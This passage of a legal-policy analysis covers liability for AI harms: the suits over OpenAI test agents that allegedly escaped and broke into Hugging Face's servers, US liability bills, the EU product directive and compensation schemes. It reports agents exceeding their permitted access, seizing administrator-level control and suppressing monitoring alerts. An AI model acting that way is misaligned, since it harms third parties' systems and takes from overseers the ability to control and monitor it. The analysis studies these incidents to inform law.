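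California's computer-crime law is slightly broader. It covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone or something else to access it. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI under this law on September 29. The "causes" wording could apply to a company whose agents did the hacking, but LASST still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. Its best evidence may be the timing. The complaint alleges that OpenAI took a compromised system offline on July 5 and resumed testing two days later. If staff understood by then that agents had reached the internet, they knew that another escape was possible. It is much less clear whether this amounts to knowingly causing a break-in at Hugging Face.

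LASST also relies on AB 316, which stops OpenAI from arguing that the AI acted autonomously. But LASST must still prove knowledge, and AB 316 applies when AI allegedly harmed the plaintiff. LASST says that, as far as it knows, nobody hacked it. It claims injury because its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators and the public about the incident. The California Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can sometimes bring an unfair-competition suit because it diverted staff time to respond to a practice that threatened its mission. That precedent may give LASST standing to sue, but it does not show that OpenAI broke the computer-crime law.

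Intent may be easier to prove in a future case. Mishcon de Reya expects that a company in OpenAI's position will now struggle to argue that the consequences were unforeseeable. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record their reasons before reducing a safeguard, because a written risk analysis can help them answer a charge of recklessness. That advice encourages at least some of the study that Ramakrishnan fears liability discourages, though a record of staff ignoring a known danger would help the other side.

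### Damage to computers and the cost of response

Hugging Face could also have sued for trespass to chattels, the tort of interfering with someone's movable property. The leading California case is *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). Kourosh Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, sent six rounds of emails criticising the company to as many as 35,000 of its employees over nearly two years. Intel asked him to stop, tried to block the messages and then sued.

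The California Supreme Court ruled for Hamidi by four votes to three. The tort required that his emails damage Intel's computers or impair how they worked, and they had done neither. Intel had lost employees' time, but that was not an injury to its computers. It also could not count what it had spent on blocking the emails, because the court thought it circular to treat the cost of preventing an injury as the injury itself.

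Hugging Face would have a stronger claim than Intel did. Hamidi used Intel's email system as anyone might, whereas OpenAI's agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers and took control of them. *Hamidi* might prevent a claim if the agents only copied secrets and left, but not if they altered files or used capacity that customers needed. The problem of intent would also come up again, since trespass requires the defendant to have interfered on purpose.

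Negligence doesn't require intent, but courts can bar negligence claims for purely financial losses. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court held that local businesses could not sue a gas company for negligence over the purely financial losses they suffered when a leak drove thousands of people from their homes near Los Angeles. The costs of engineers' time, outside investigators and new passwords are also purely financial losses unless Hugging Face can tie them to damaged property.

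The table compares the ways in which Hugging Face could have tried to recover those costs.

| Claim | What OpenAI must have done | Harm that counts | Does it cover the cost of response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Federal computer-crime law** | Accessed the computers intentionally | Damage or loss, usually at least $5,000 in a year | Yes |
| **California computer-crime law** | Accessed them knowingly, or knowingly caused the access | Damage or loss | Yes |
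| **Trespass to chattels** | Interfered intentionally | Damage to computers or impaired functioning | Probably not by itself |
| **Negligence** | Failed to take reasonable care | Usually personal injury or property damage | Usually not without property damage |

To recover the cost of responding to a break-in, a company usually has to prove intent or knowledge, because negligence law usually doesn't cover that cost. Suppose Hugging Face spent $3 million on its response, and a jury found that OpenAI had been careless but had not known what its agents were doing. Hugging Face might recover nothing. The federal act would not help, because it expressly bars private suits over the negligent design of software.

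Ramakrishnan's proposal to widen the duty of care would fill this gap, since breaking into a company's servers plainly resembles serious human wrongdoing.

Glock takes the absence of a tort case less seriously. In an interview that September, reported by Townhall, he said of the break-in that there is no tort case without actual damages. He added that criminal liability is also possible but depends on intent. His view describes California law fairly well if the agents damaged nothing. But Glock wants AI companies to pay for the harm they cause, and a company that leaves Hugging Face to cover the cost of responding to the attack has not done that.

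Hugging Face indicated that it would not take legal action, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). The article also reports that Nvidia, which makes AI chips, announced an agreement in September to buy Hugging Face. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said there were "structural reasons" why Hugging Face was doing nothing. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had said on television in August that the attack "felt very weird and unprecedented to us", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

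Private liability depends on victims being willing to sue, and a company may have good commercial reasons not to sue over a modest loss. The punitive damages Weil proposes for warning incidents would not have helped here, because they also require a plaintiff. Other victims may not know that they have a claim. In July of that year, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered three organisations' systems during tests, and two of the organisations had not noticed.

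### The complaint in *People v. OpenAI*

Governments had fewer reasons to hold back. By August 4, 15 state attorneys general, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, had told OpenAI to preserve its records of the break-in (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026). They also demanded that OpenAI stop the tests until it could show that they were safe (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*), but a letter could not compel it to stop.

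California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena soon after. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) quotes him as saying that developers have a "moral and legal responsibility" to prevent cyberattacks by their models during testing as well as after release. On November 16, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court.

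The first claim is under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice. Bonta alleges that OpenAI let its agents enter other people's systems without permission. He also alleges that the company told the public its tests ran under strict controls and constant oversight while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped (The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*). California's law fits this case better than Florida's consumer statute, because testing a model can be a business practice even if the company has not offered the model to anyone.

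The second claim is public nuisance. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that unsafe tests are not useful enough to society to justify the danger they create for companies, public bodies and people online. The attorney general's office said the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

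OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, but they include more than the Hugging Face break-in. The complaint says that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June and that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. An ninh Thủ đô reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the incidents.

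So an investigation under older law produced information that SB 53's reporting duties apparently had not. It did so only after a widely reported break-in, and the information was incomplete. The complaint describes OpenAI's answers to the subpoenas as a "smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages.

Neither claim depends on SB 53, and IBTimes UK's account of the complaint mentions no breach of it. Bonta might still add an SB 53 claim if the evidence showed that OpenAI had broken its published safety framework.

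Bonta wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as a violation, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 between them. The total would be $3.5 million if it counted each of the 700 agents, and $85 million if it counted each of the 17,000 actions. Separate violations for misleading the public could add more. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, but it may be hard to show that a failed test of an unreleased model earned any.

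The injunction could change OpenAI's conduct more than the money would. It would force the company to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*.

OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has found. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). OpenAI is not excused because other labs have the same problem, although common practice can affect what a court considers reasonable. Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on November 22, according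 to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*, but no court has yet ruled on them.

### What a court must find before it stops future harm

Courts can award damages for past harm and issue injunctions that govern future conduct. California's Unfair Competition Law lets a court restrain anyone who "proposes to engage" in an unlawful or unfair practice. A nuisance suit can also lead to an order to remove a hazard. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court largely upheld an order that made three companies pay to deal with lead paint in homes built before 1951. The money was meant to protect children who would later live in those homes, not to compensate children the paint had already poisoned.

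To get an injunction on the nuisance claim, California has to show that:

- OpenAI's testing interferes with a right that the public shares, and affects a considerable number of people
- the interference is substantial
- the harm outweighs the social value of the conduct
- OpenAI's conduct caused the interference
- the interference will probably continue or happen again

The state may find it hardest to show that the harm was public. Hugging Face is one company, and 80 separate incidents with different victims do not necessarily amount to an injury to the public. The state can answer that many people depend on Hugging Face and that several of the other incidents involved government systems. Bonta's complaint also relies on danger to critical infrastructure, which everyone uses, but OpenAI's agents are not known to have disrupted any.

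The state has a better argument on social value. Tests of hacking ability are useful, partly because they can reveal a danger before release. But Bonta objects to unsafe tests, and OpenAI could get most of the same information from tests in a properly isolated system. The court would therefore compare the cost of better isolation and monitoring with the harm they would prevent. OpenAI has said it is already paying for better isolation and monitoring.

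Those improvements help OpenAI argue against an injunction. In *People v. Toomey* (1984), a California appeals court held that an injunction is not justified if past violations will probably not recur. OpenAI can say that it has isolated its tests more thoroughly and restricted internet access. Bonta can reply that more than 80 losses of control make another one likely. He also cites OpenAI's report from early October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. California's rules of evidence bar him from using later safety improvements to prove that OpenAI had been negligent.

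This test works much better for frequent accidents than for rare disasters. Suppose OpenAI's tests carry a 60% chance of another break-in within a year and a 1% chance of one that disables a hospital network. A judge could not call the hospital attack likely but could order better isolation because of the ordinary break-ins, and the same isolation would reduce the risk to hospitals. Such an order would do nothing about a terrorist who asks a released model for help with a weapon, and there may be no earlier, smaller incident to justify an injunction against that danger.

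In November, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models (Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Like Bonta, they rely on unfair competition and nuisance law. Their evidence includes past hacks and executives' warnings that AI could destroy humanity. The hacks would support an order about containment, as they do in Bonta's case. To justify halting all new models, the judge would have to accept a disputed forecast of catastrophe and decide that it outweighs the models' possible benefits to users.

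### Judges as authors of safety rules

OpenAI has argued before that courts should leave AI regulation to other branches of government. In 2025 a Hawaii resident sued to keep ChatGPT out of the state until the company could show that it had adequate safety measures. The plaintiff's Scientific American essay, *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, reports that OpenAI called AI regulation a "political question" for Congress and the president. That argument has some force against a suit that asks a judge to decide whether a whole state may have ChatGPT, but it is weaker against California's suit, which concerns particular break-ins and relies on laws the state legislature passed.

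A more practical objection is that judges would have to design safety measures without the staff or training to do it well. LASST tries to avoid this by asking for an order that forbids OpenAI from "knowingly accessing" computers without authorization, directly or through its agents. But such an order would largely repeat existing law, and it would not cover an escape that OpenAI failed to notice. Bonta's request for monitoring and secure testing would do more to prevent an escape, but someone would have to decide how isolated a test must be, which agents to monitor and how quickly staff must respond to an alert.

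A judge could rely on experts from both sides and revise the order as the technology changes. OpenAI and the state could also negotiate the terms, and the judge could then punish the company for breaking them. Since OpenAI says it is already strengthening its controls, an agreement might consist largely of promises it has made voluntarily. Making those promises enforceable would still be a gain, because until now OpenAI could drop many of them without a court's permission. An agreement would also give the company a large say in its own rules, as SB 53 does.

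A statute could still leave judges to decide whether to block a dangerous model. Anthropic's AEGIS draft would do so, but after an outside evaluator had assessed the company and the Commerce Department had made its case. A nuisance suit has no such preparation, so the judge starts with whatever the attorney general has managed to learn. Bonta complains that OpenAI has not answered his detailed questions.

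Several judges could also give OpenAI conflicting instructions. Florida wants a court to bar new models without outside approval. Eight other states want an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. OpenAI cannot easily train one model for Florida and another for California, so the strictest order might in practice apply everywhere, even in states where judges had considered the same evidence and refused to go as far.

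An injunction in *People v. OpenAI* would not bind competitors either, so Anthropic, whose own break-ins resulted from a misconfigured test, would not have to change anything.

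## New liability laws for injuries that existing law covers poorly

An injunction could force OpenAI to isolate its tests properly, but it would not repay Hugging Face for responding to the attack. Existing law can also leave other victims of AI uncompensated. Some cannot find out which company's model injured them, or have a kind of loss that negligence law rarely covers. Families with claims against Character.AI may find little money left to collect. Legislation that dealt only with future catastrophes would not help any of these victims.

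### Whether the gaps need a statute

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that liability for creators was the best guarantee of safety. Someone who prefers lawsuits to rules can still think that liability law needs changing. Stanciuc also quotes Weil, who warned that an AI agent might act in ways that would be criminal if a person did them, and that "no one could be liable under current law".

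The Future of Life Institute calls proving negligence or a defect an "impossible burden" when only a few companies have the evidence about a model's design and training. That overstates the problem for chatbot users. Adam Raine's parents, for example, had his conversations and could ask a court for OpenAI's records. The description is more accurate for people injured by an AI agent they never dealt with.

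The model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) removes the need to prove negligence or a defect only for catastrophic harm, which includes 100 or more deaths. The deaths can accumulate over time, so the 500 families in the medical-advice example could qualify. Bowen Wan's death alone would not qualify, although her parents need the same kind of evidence as those families.

Daniel Lyons of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* (2025) that AI needs no liability rules of its own. He says a job applicant rejected because of race suffers the same harm whether the cause was a biased manager, a faulty spreadsheet or an algorithm. He would apply ordinary law to all three and, as Utah does, stop companies from using AI as an excuse. He argues that special penalties for AI would discourage companies from using it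 even where it would be fairer than people, and would favour large firms that can afford lawyers and audits.

In some cases, courts have applied ordinary law to AI without much trouble. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, describes how Jake Moffatt bought full-price tickets after Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount later. A Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for what the chatbot told him. Stone (2026), in *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?*, describes a newer test of ordinary law, in which a woman is suing xAI and alleges that its chatbot altered photographs of her into sexual images. She is suing only the company, not the users who requested the images, and most of her claims are standard ones such as defective design, negligence and public nuisance.

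Moffatt knew whom to sue, had the false statement in writing and could show what it had cost him. Lyons's job applicant also knows which employer turned him down. Their cases provide little evidence of how well existing law serves victims who lack that information. Lyons accepts that if AI exposes a class of decisions that the law protects poorly, "the fault is with the law". That view is compatible with a statute that closes the gap for everyone, whether or not AI caused the injury.

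Whether liability keeps useful products off the market also depends on who benefits. Suppose a diagnostic model saves fifty patients and injures five. If the maker must compensate the five, it can cover the cost by charging all the patients who expect to benefit. It cannot do that if the product is free or most of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for it, so liability is more likely to deter those products. The advantage for large firms comes mainly from fixed costs such as annual audits, whereas damages rise with the number of people a product injures, so a start-up with few users should owe less.

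Courts adapt, but it can take a long time. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court let a driver sue a carmaker over a defective wheel even though he had bought the car from a dealer. Some states kept the old rule for decades, and people injured there in the meantime often had no claim against the manufacturer.

### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the most detailed of the federal liability bills in September 2025. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would treat AI systems as products and let people sue in federal court on any of four grounds:

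- the developer designed the system carelessly
- the developer failed to give adequate warnings
- the system did not live up to an explicit promise about it
- the system had a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous when people used it, or misused it in a foreseeable way

The last ground is a form of strict liability, since a developer would be liable even if it had taken "all possible care". The victim would still have to prove that there was a defect and that it caused the harm. The reference to misuse would make it harder for OpenAI to argue, as it has in Raine's case, that a user broke its terms of service.

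The bill would help claimants prove their cases. A claimant who alleges a careless design normally has to show that a reasonable alternative existed, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". A court could infer a defect from the incident itself if defects ordinarily cause such incidents and other causes did not fully explain this one. A product that did not comply with an applicable safety law would automatically count as defective for the risks that law addresses.

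It covers losses well beyond those in ordinary negligence law, including financial and reputational injury, emotional distress, and "distortion of a person's behavior" that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. A user whose delusion a chatbot had reinforced for weeks could sue without showing a physical injury. Account holders whose money an agent had stolen could also sue, but they would still need to show carelessness, a broken promise or a defect.

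If a developer is insolvent, the victim could recover to the same extent from the deployer, which is the business that used the system or offered it to others. For example, a patient injured by an insolvent start-up's triage chatbot could collect from the hospital that installed it. That would give hospitals a reason to check a supplier's finances and insurance before buying. But the rule would not help victims when the insolvent developer is also the only deployer. Character Technologies ran its own app, so if it became insolvent, injured users would have no other deployer to recover from.

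The bill would also void contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes one large AI provider whose commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Under the bill, such a clause could not shield the provider from an injured person's claim.

The bill has two gaps that matter for a case like the Hugging Face break-in. Its heading refers to liability for harm to a "business or consumer", but the section on who may sue lists only individuals, classes of individuals, state attorneys general and the U.S. Attorney General, so a company could not sue in its own name. The test for a defective design also applies to the product "at the time of sale or distribution", which fits poorly with an experimental model that its developer never released.

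Bexis (2025), a writer on a blog for lawyers who defend drug and device makers, objects that the bill's findings cite teenagers' deaths although no court had yet held a chatbot developer liable for such a death. Asking for evidence before Congress rewrites product law is fair. But most tort cases settle, as the leading case here did, so a legislature that waits for verdicts may get only a few, after a long delay.

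### The Blackburn and House drafts

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, included similar liability rules in a much larger package, the Trump America AI Act, which she released as a discussion draft on March 18, 2026. Stone's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (2026) reports that developers would face negligence, strict liability and warranty claims for much the same losses as in the AI LEAD Act. Plaintiffs would not have to show an alternative design when the existing one is manifestly unreasonable, and contracts that unreasonably limit liability would be unenforceable. PYMNTS's *Sen. Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of Bill to Set Federal 'Framework'* (2026) adds that state attorneys general would keep the power to hold developers liable for defective products.

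Her draft goes further on chatbots. It would impose a duty of care on their developers and treat a breach like a violation of an FTC rule. The FTC could then seek a fine for a knowing first offence, which it usually cannot do now. The draft would also repeal Section 230 two years after enactment. It runs to nearly 300 pages, with rules on copyright, political bias and the electricity bills of data centres, so a senator who supports the liability rules may still object to other parts.

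The House draft covers fewer situations but requires victims to prove less. Representative Lori Trahan released it on October 7, 2026, as the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, according to Targeted News Service. It covers harm done by AI agents, and Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue the developers. Stanciuc writes that a developer would be responsible even if it had taken reasonable care.

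| | AI LEAD Act | Blackburn draft | CLAIM Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who may sue** | Individuals, classes of individuals, state attorneys general and the U.S. Attorney General | Private claimants and attorneys general | Third parties harmed by AI agents |
| **For what** | Physical, property, financial, reputational and emotional harm | Much the same | Harm that an AI agent causes |
| **What the claimant must prove** | Carelessness, a broken promise or a dangerous defect, and that it caused the harm | Much the same | Harm caused by the agent; reasonable care is no defence |
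| **Status** | Introduced September 29, 2025 | Discussion draft, March 18, 2026 | Discussion draft, October 7, 2026 |

Suppose an AI agent told to make money breaks into bank accounts. Under the AI LEAD Act or Blackburn's draft, the account holders could claim for their purely financial loss but would have to trace it to carelessness or a defect. Under the CLAIM Act, the developer could not avoid liability by showing that it had been careful. The AI LEAD Act and Blackburn's draft would help Wan's parents more than the CLAIM Act would, because their daughter was a user taking advice from a chatbot, not a third party harmed by an agent.

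The CLAIM Act is therefore strictest on events that resemble the break-in at Hugging Face. A narrower bill, which Hawley announced on October 1 with Democratic Senator Chris Murphy, is also strictest on such events. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that developers would be civilly and criminally liable if they had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. This would fill the gap in the federal hacking statute, which requires intentional access. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, so it would have difficulty denying that it had reason to know they could.

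Members of Congress are addressing both catastrophes and ordinary injuries. *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee presented a separate framework for "catastrophic" risks on the day Trahan released her draft. The SAFE AI Act would combine safety standards and liability to third parties in a single bill. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports that the party is working on all three subjects for the Congress that begins in January.

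### People injured before the law changed

Any of these bills could come too late for the people whose injuries prompted it. American courts presume that a new statute does not change the legal consequences of past conduct unless the legislature clearly says so. In *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), a trial judge had found that a co-worker sexually harassed Barbara Landgraf, but the law then in force gave her no damages. Congress authorized damages for such cases while her appeal was pending, but the U.S. Supreme Court held that she could not recover them under the new law.

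The AI LEAD Act tries to avoid that result. It would apply to any suit filed on or after the day it became law, even if the injury came earlier. A victim would normally have four years to sue after discovering the harm and its cause, and for a child that period would not start until the age of 18. Because coverage depends on when the suit is filed, the Raine family's existing case, filed in August 2025, would stay under state law, while a family that suffered the same loss that year and waited to sue could use the new act. To use it, the Raines would have to file a second suit and persuade a judge to hear it.

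Mondaq's summary of the bill warns of "potential due process and fairness concerns". A developer that released a chatbot in 2024 could not have planned for a law that did not exist, and a law passed now cannot change how careful it was then. So the usual argument that liability encourages care does not justify applying the bill retroactively. Congress would need another reason, such as making the company that profited from a product pay for the injuries the product caused.

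The Supreme Court accepted a reason of that kind in *Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining* (1976), which upheld a law that made coal companies pay benefits to miners with black lung disease, including miners who had left the industry before the law passed. But in *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), a 1992 law made a company pay for the health care of miners it had last employed in the 1960s, and five justices thought that unconstitutional, though they did not agree on why.

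The AI LEAD Act looks more like the first case. It would reach back a few years rather than thirty, and a developer in 2024 already knew that people could sue it for negligence. The parts of the Act that add most to existing law are the most open to challenge. A company could object more strongly to paying for a purely financial loss that created no liability at the time, or to a civil penalty, which would punish it without compensating anyone. In *Landgraf* the Court said that punitive damages for past conduct would raise "a serious constitutional question". Congress could lower the risk by applying only the compensation rules to earlier injuries.

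Courts have an advantage over legislatures in addressing past injuries, because when a judge changes a common-law rule, the new rule usually applies to the case before the court, whose facts are in the past. If a court adopted Ramakrishnan's wider duty of care in a suit over a 2025 injury, that victim would benefit. Past victims therefore have more to gain than future victims from courts changing common-law rules, because future victims can also benefit from a statute.

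### The European Union's Product Liability Directive

The EU has already rewritten its product liability law with software in mind. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, requires member states to put the new rules into national law by December 9, 2026. The rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after that date, so someone injured in 2027 by a model released in 2025 would normally have to rely on the older directive of 1985. According to a recital in the new directive's explanatory preamble, a substantial software update can make the altered product count as new, so companies and victims will probably argue over which updates were substantial.

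The directive's definition of a product includes software, which settles a question American courts are still debating. The preamble specifically mentions AI systems and states that software counts as a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

It also says that information is not a product, which leaves some doubt about whether it covers a chatbot's advice. In a 2021 case under the old directive, a reader of an Austrian newspaper followed a health column that said to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours, when the author meant minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer could compare its chatbot's medical advice to that column. The victim could answer that the software generating the advice is defective,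 just as American plaintiffs distinguish between an app and its words.

A claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive makes this easier in several steps:

1. If the claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
2. If the company does not disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective.
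3. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
4. If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that one caused the other.
5. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely.

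The company can rebut any of these presumptions. Disclosure is a bigger change in Europe than it would be in the United States, where plaintiffs already have discovery. The last step could help most with AI, because an expert may be able to show, without finding the exact fault, that a model probably gave dangerous advice because of its training.

The directive covers fewer kinds of loss than the American bills. Only individuals can claim, and it covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. It excludes property used only for professional purposes, and according to its preamble, purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves create liability.

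The directive would therefore recognise the loss of a user who needed psychiatric care after a chatbot reinforced a delusion, though an American court might not. The directive would not cover a person whose account an AI agent had emptied, or a woman whose only injury was a sexual deepfake. Hugging Face could not have brought a claim under the directive at all.

The separate AI Liability Directive would have covered some of these losses. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022. It dealt with fault-based claims under national law, which companies can also bring and which in many countries cover financial loss and discrimination. It would have given claimants better access to evidence about high-risk systems and let courts presume that a company's fault had caused what its AI did. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable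 agreement" on it. Several governments and much of the industry had doubted that Europe needed it on top of the AI Act and the new product rules.

The withdrawal leaves victims who aren't covered by the product directive to rely on 27 national systems. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, adds that some cases will cross more than one border, and gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on a free American model. A patient who receives bad advice can probably sue the local company, but it is unsettled whether the American developer owes the patient anything.

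### How injuries lead to rules for the next case

A lawsuit can compensate an injured person, and legislators can also learn from it which precaution was missing and require that precaution of every company. Laws on companion chatbots developed in this way. Megan Garcia, whose son died after months of talking to Character.AI's chatbots, supported California's Senate Bill 243, which took effect on January 1, 2026. The law requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be children that they are talking to an AI.

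The bill also lets an injured user sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A family can show that the company lacked a procedure the law required, and need not persuade a jury that a reasonable company would have had one. The family must still show that the violation caused the user's injury.

California has since added stricter duties. According to Blank Rome's *The BR Privacy, Security & AI Download* (2026), Senate Bill 1119, known as Adam's Law, requires operators to determine users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. Operators that admit children must assess risks, prepare for crises, offer parental controls and pay for independent safety audits. An intentional violation can cost up to $15,000 per affected child. These duties apply before an injury occurs and address the failures that Garcia and the Raine family alleged, such as missing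 age checks and conversations that continued after a warning sign.

After a flood of sexual deepfakes from Grok in early 2026, the EU tightened its AI Act by banning AI "nudification" apps and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. According to the European Commission, the ban began to apply on December 2, 2026. The Act's fines for banned practices can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

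Older laws mostly dealt with the person who made or shared an intimate image, and the victim often cannot identify that person. In the United States, the federal Take It Down Act of 2025 gives platforms 48 hours to remove an image after a valid request. This limits the damage, but other people have already seen the image by the time it is removed. The European ban applies to the tool, so authorities can act before anyone has uploaded a photograph.

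A ban suits nudification apps because they have almost no legitimate use to weigh against the injuries. Many users value companion chatbots, so the California laws regulate how companies run them rather than ban them. Legislators could make both choices with some confidence because the injuries had already happened many times, but they don't have that experience when they write a statute on catastrophic risk.

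### Compensation without fault

Even with better rules of proof, victims would still have to sue, and lawsuits are a poor way to recover small losses. Haykel mentions a reporter whose OpenAI agent spent $31.43 on eggs without his permission, which is too little for any lawyer to take the case. For larger injuries the problem is delay, as the families suing OpenAI in California have found. Haykel therefore considers a "net", a scheme that would pay victims quickly without deciding who was to blame.

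Kyle Logue, a law professor at the University of Michigan, proposes in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* making manufacturers and deployers pay for all physical injuries that arise from the use of AI systems such as self-driving cars, medical AI and robots. He models the scheme on workers' compensation, under which employees receive fixed benefits for injuries at work and give up the right to sue their employer. An agency would decide claims and pay them according to a schedule, and victims could no longer bring state tort claims for injuries the scheme covered.

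Logue thinks this is justified only if three conditions hold:

- The company can prevent the injuries more cheaply than anyone else whom the threat of paying would influence.
- Consumers have little financial reason to be careful, partly because their health insurers do not charge more to people who use risky AI products.
- The remaining accidents are mostly independent of one another, so the company can insure against them and include the cost in the price.

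Geistfeld draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same fact about health insurance, because he worries that customers will pay twice for cover they already have. Logue replies, in effect, that health insurance pays the bill without making anyone choose a safer product. Both can be right, and which concern matters more depends on how many injuries the companies would prevent. A scheme could reduce the double payment by covering only what health insurance leaves out, but that would also weaken the companies' reason to prevent injuries.

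The third condition is the hardest for general-purpose AI to meet because every copy of a model shares the same flaws, whereas one driver's mistake does not make other drivers crash. If an update made a popular chatbot give dangerous advice about seizure medicines, hundreds of people could be hurt in a week. Logue excludes financial advice from his scheme because market losses hit many people at once and nobody can insure against them. The same reasoning would exclude catastrophes, and perhaps some injuries from widely used chatbots.

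If a scheme like Logue's covered chatbots, Wan's parents would not have to prove that OpenAI was careless or that ChatGPT was a defective product. But an agency would still have to decide whether her death arose from the chatbot's advice, her epilepsy or a decision she had already made. Causation is easier to decide in workers' compensation, because an injury on a factory floor usually has an obvious connection to the job. Victims of financial loss, defamation or deepfakes would get nothing, since their injuries are not physical.

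The scheme would also leave the public less informed, because without tort suits there would be no discovery. The public might not have learned, for example, of the allegation that OpenAI's monitoring had repeatedly flagged Raine's messages. A legislature could make up for that by requiring companies to give the agency their safety records with each claim, and requiring the agency to publish what it learns.

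A compensation fund could pay victims when the defendant is insolvent, which liability rules alone cannot ensure. The United States has compensated people injured by vaccines from such a fund since the 1980s. It is financed by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease that a vaccine prevents, so the money is available even if a manufacturer fails. A levy of ten cents a year on each of 300 million chatbot users would raise $30 million, enough for sixty awards of $500,000. The EU's product directive allows member states to set up similar schemes for victims who cannot collect because the defendant is insolvent, preferably without public money.

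A flat levy would charge careful and careless developers the same amount, so it would not improve safety. Workers' compensation bases most employers' premiums on their injury records, and an AI fund could set developers' contributions the same way. Tran objects that vaccines protect the whole public while much of AI may not, which makes it harder to justify using taxpayers' money to cover a private industry's risks. Making developers pay for the fund would meet this objection.

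### Organising the law around protected interests

The Homeland Security Newswire article that proposes organising AI law around privacy, autonomy, equality and safety criticises this piecemeal approach. It describes laws on particular technologies, such as the Take It Down Act, as crucial but argues that they leave a patchwork. A statute on companion chatbots may no longer cover a company that changes its product slightly, even if the new version encourages the same dependence in teenagers.

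The approach is most useful for deciding which losses the law should recognise. It treats manipulation and unhealthy dependence as injuries to autonomy, so victims do not have to fit them into older categories such as physical harm. The AI LEAD Act similarly lists the distortion of a person's behaviour as a kind of harm. But such broad interests need limits, because advertisers and friends also influence people's choices. The bill covers only distortion that a reasonable person would find highly offensive, and courts would need many cases to work out what that means for a chatbot that flatters its users.

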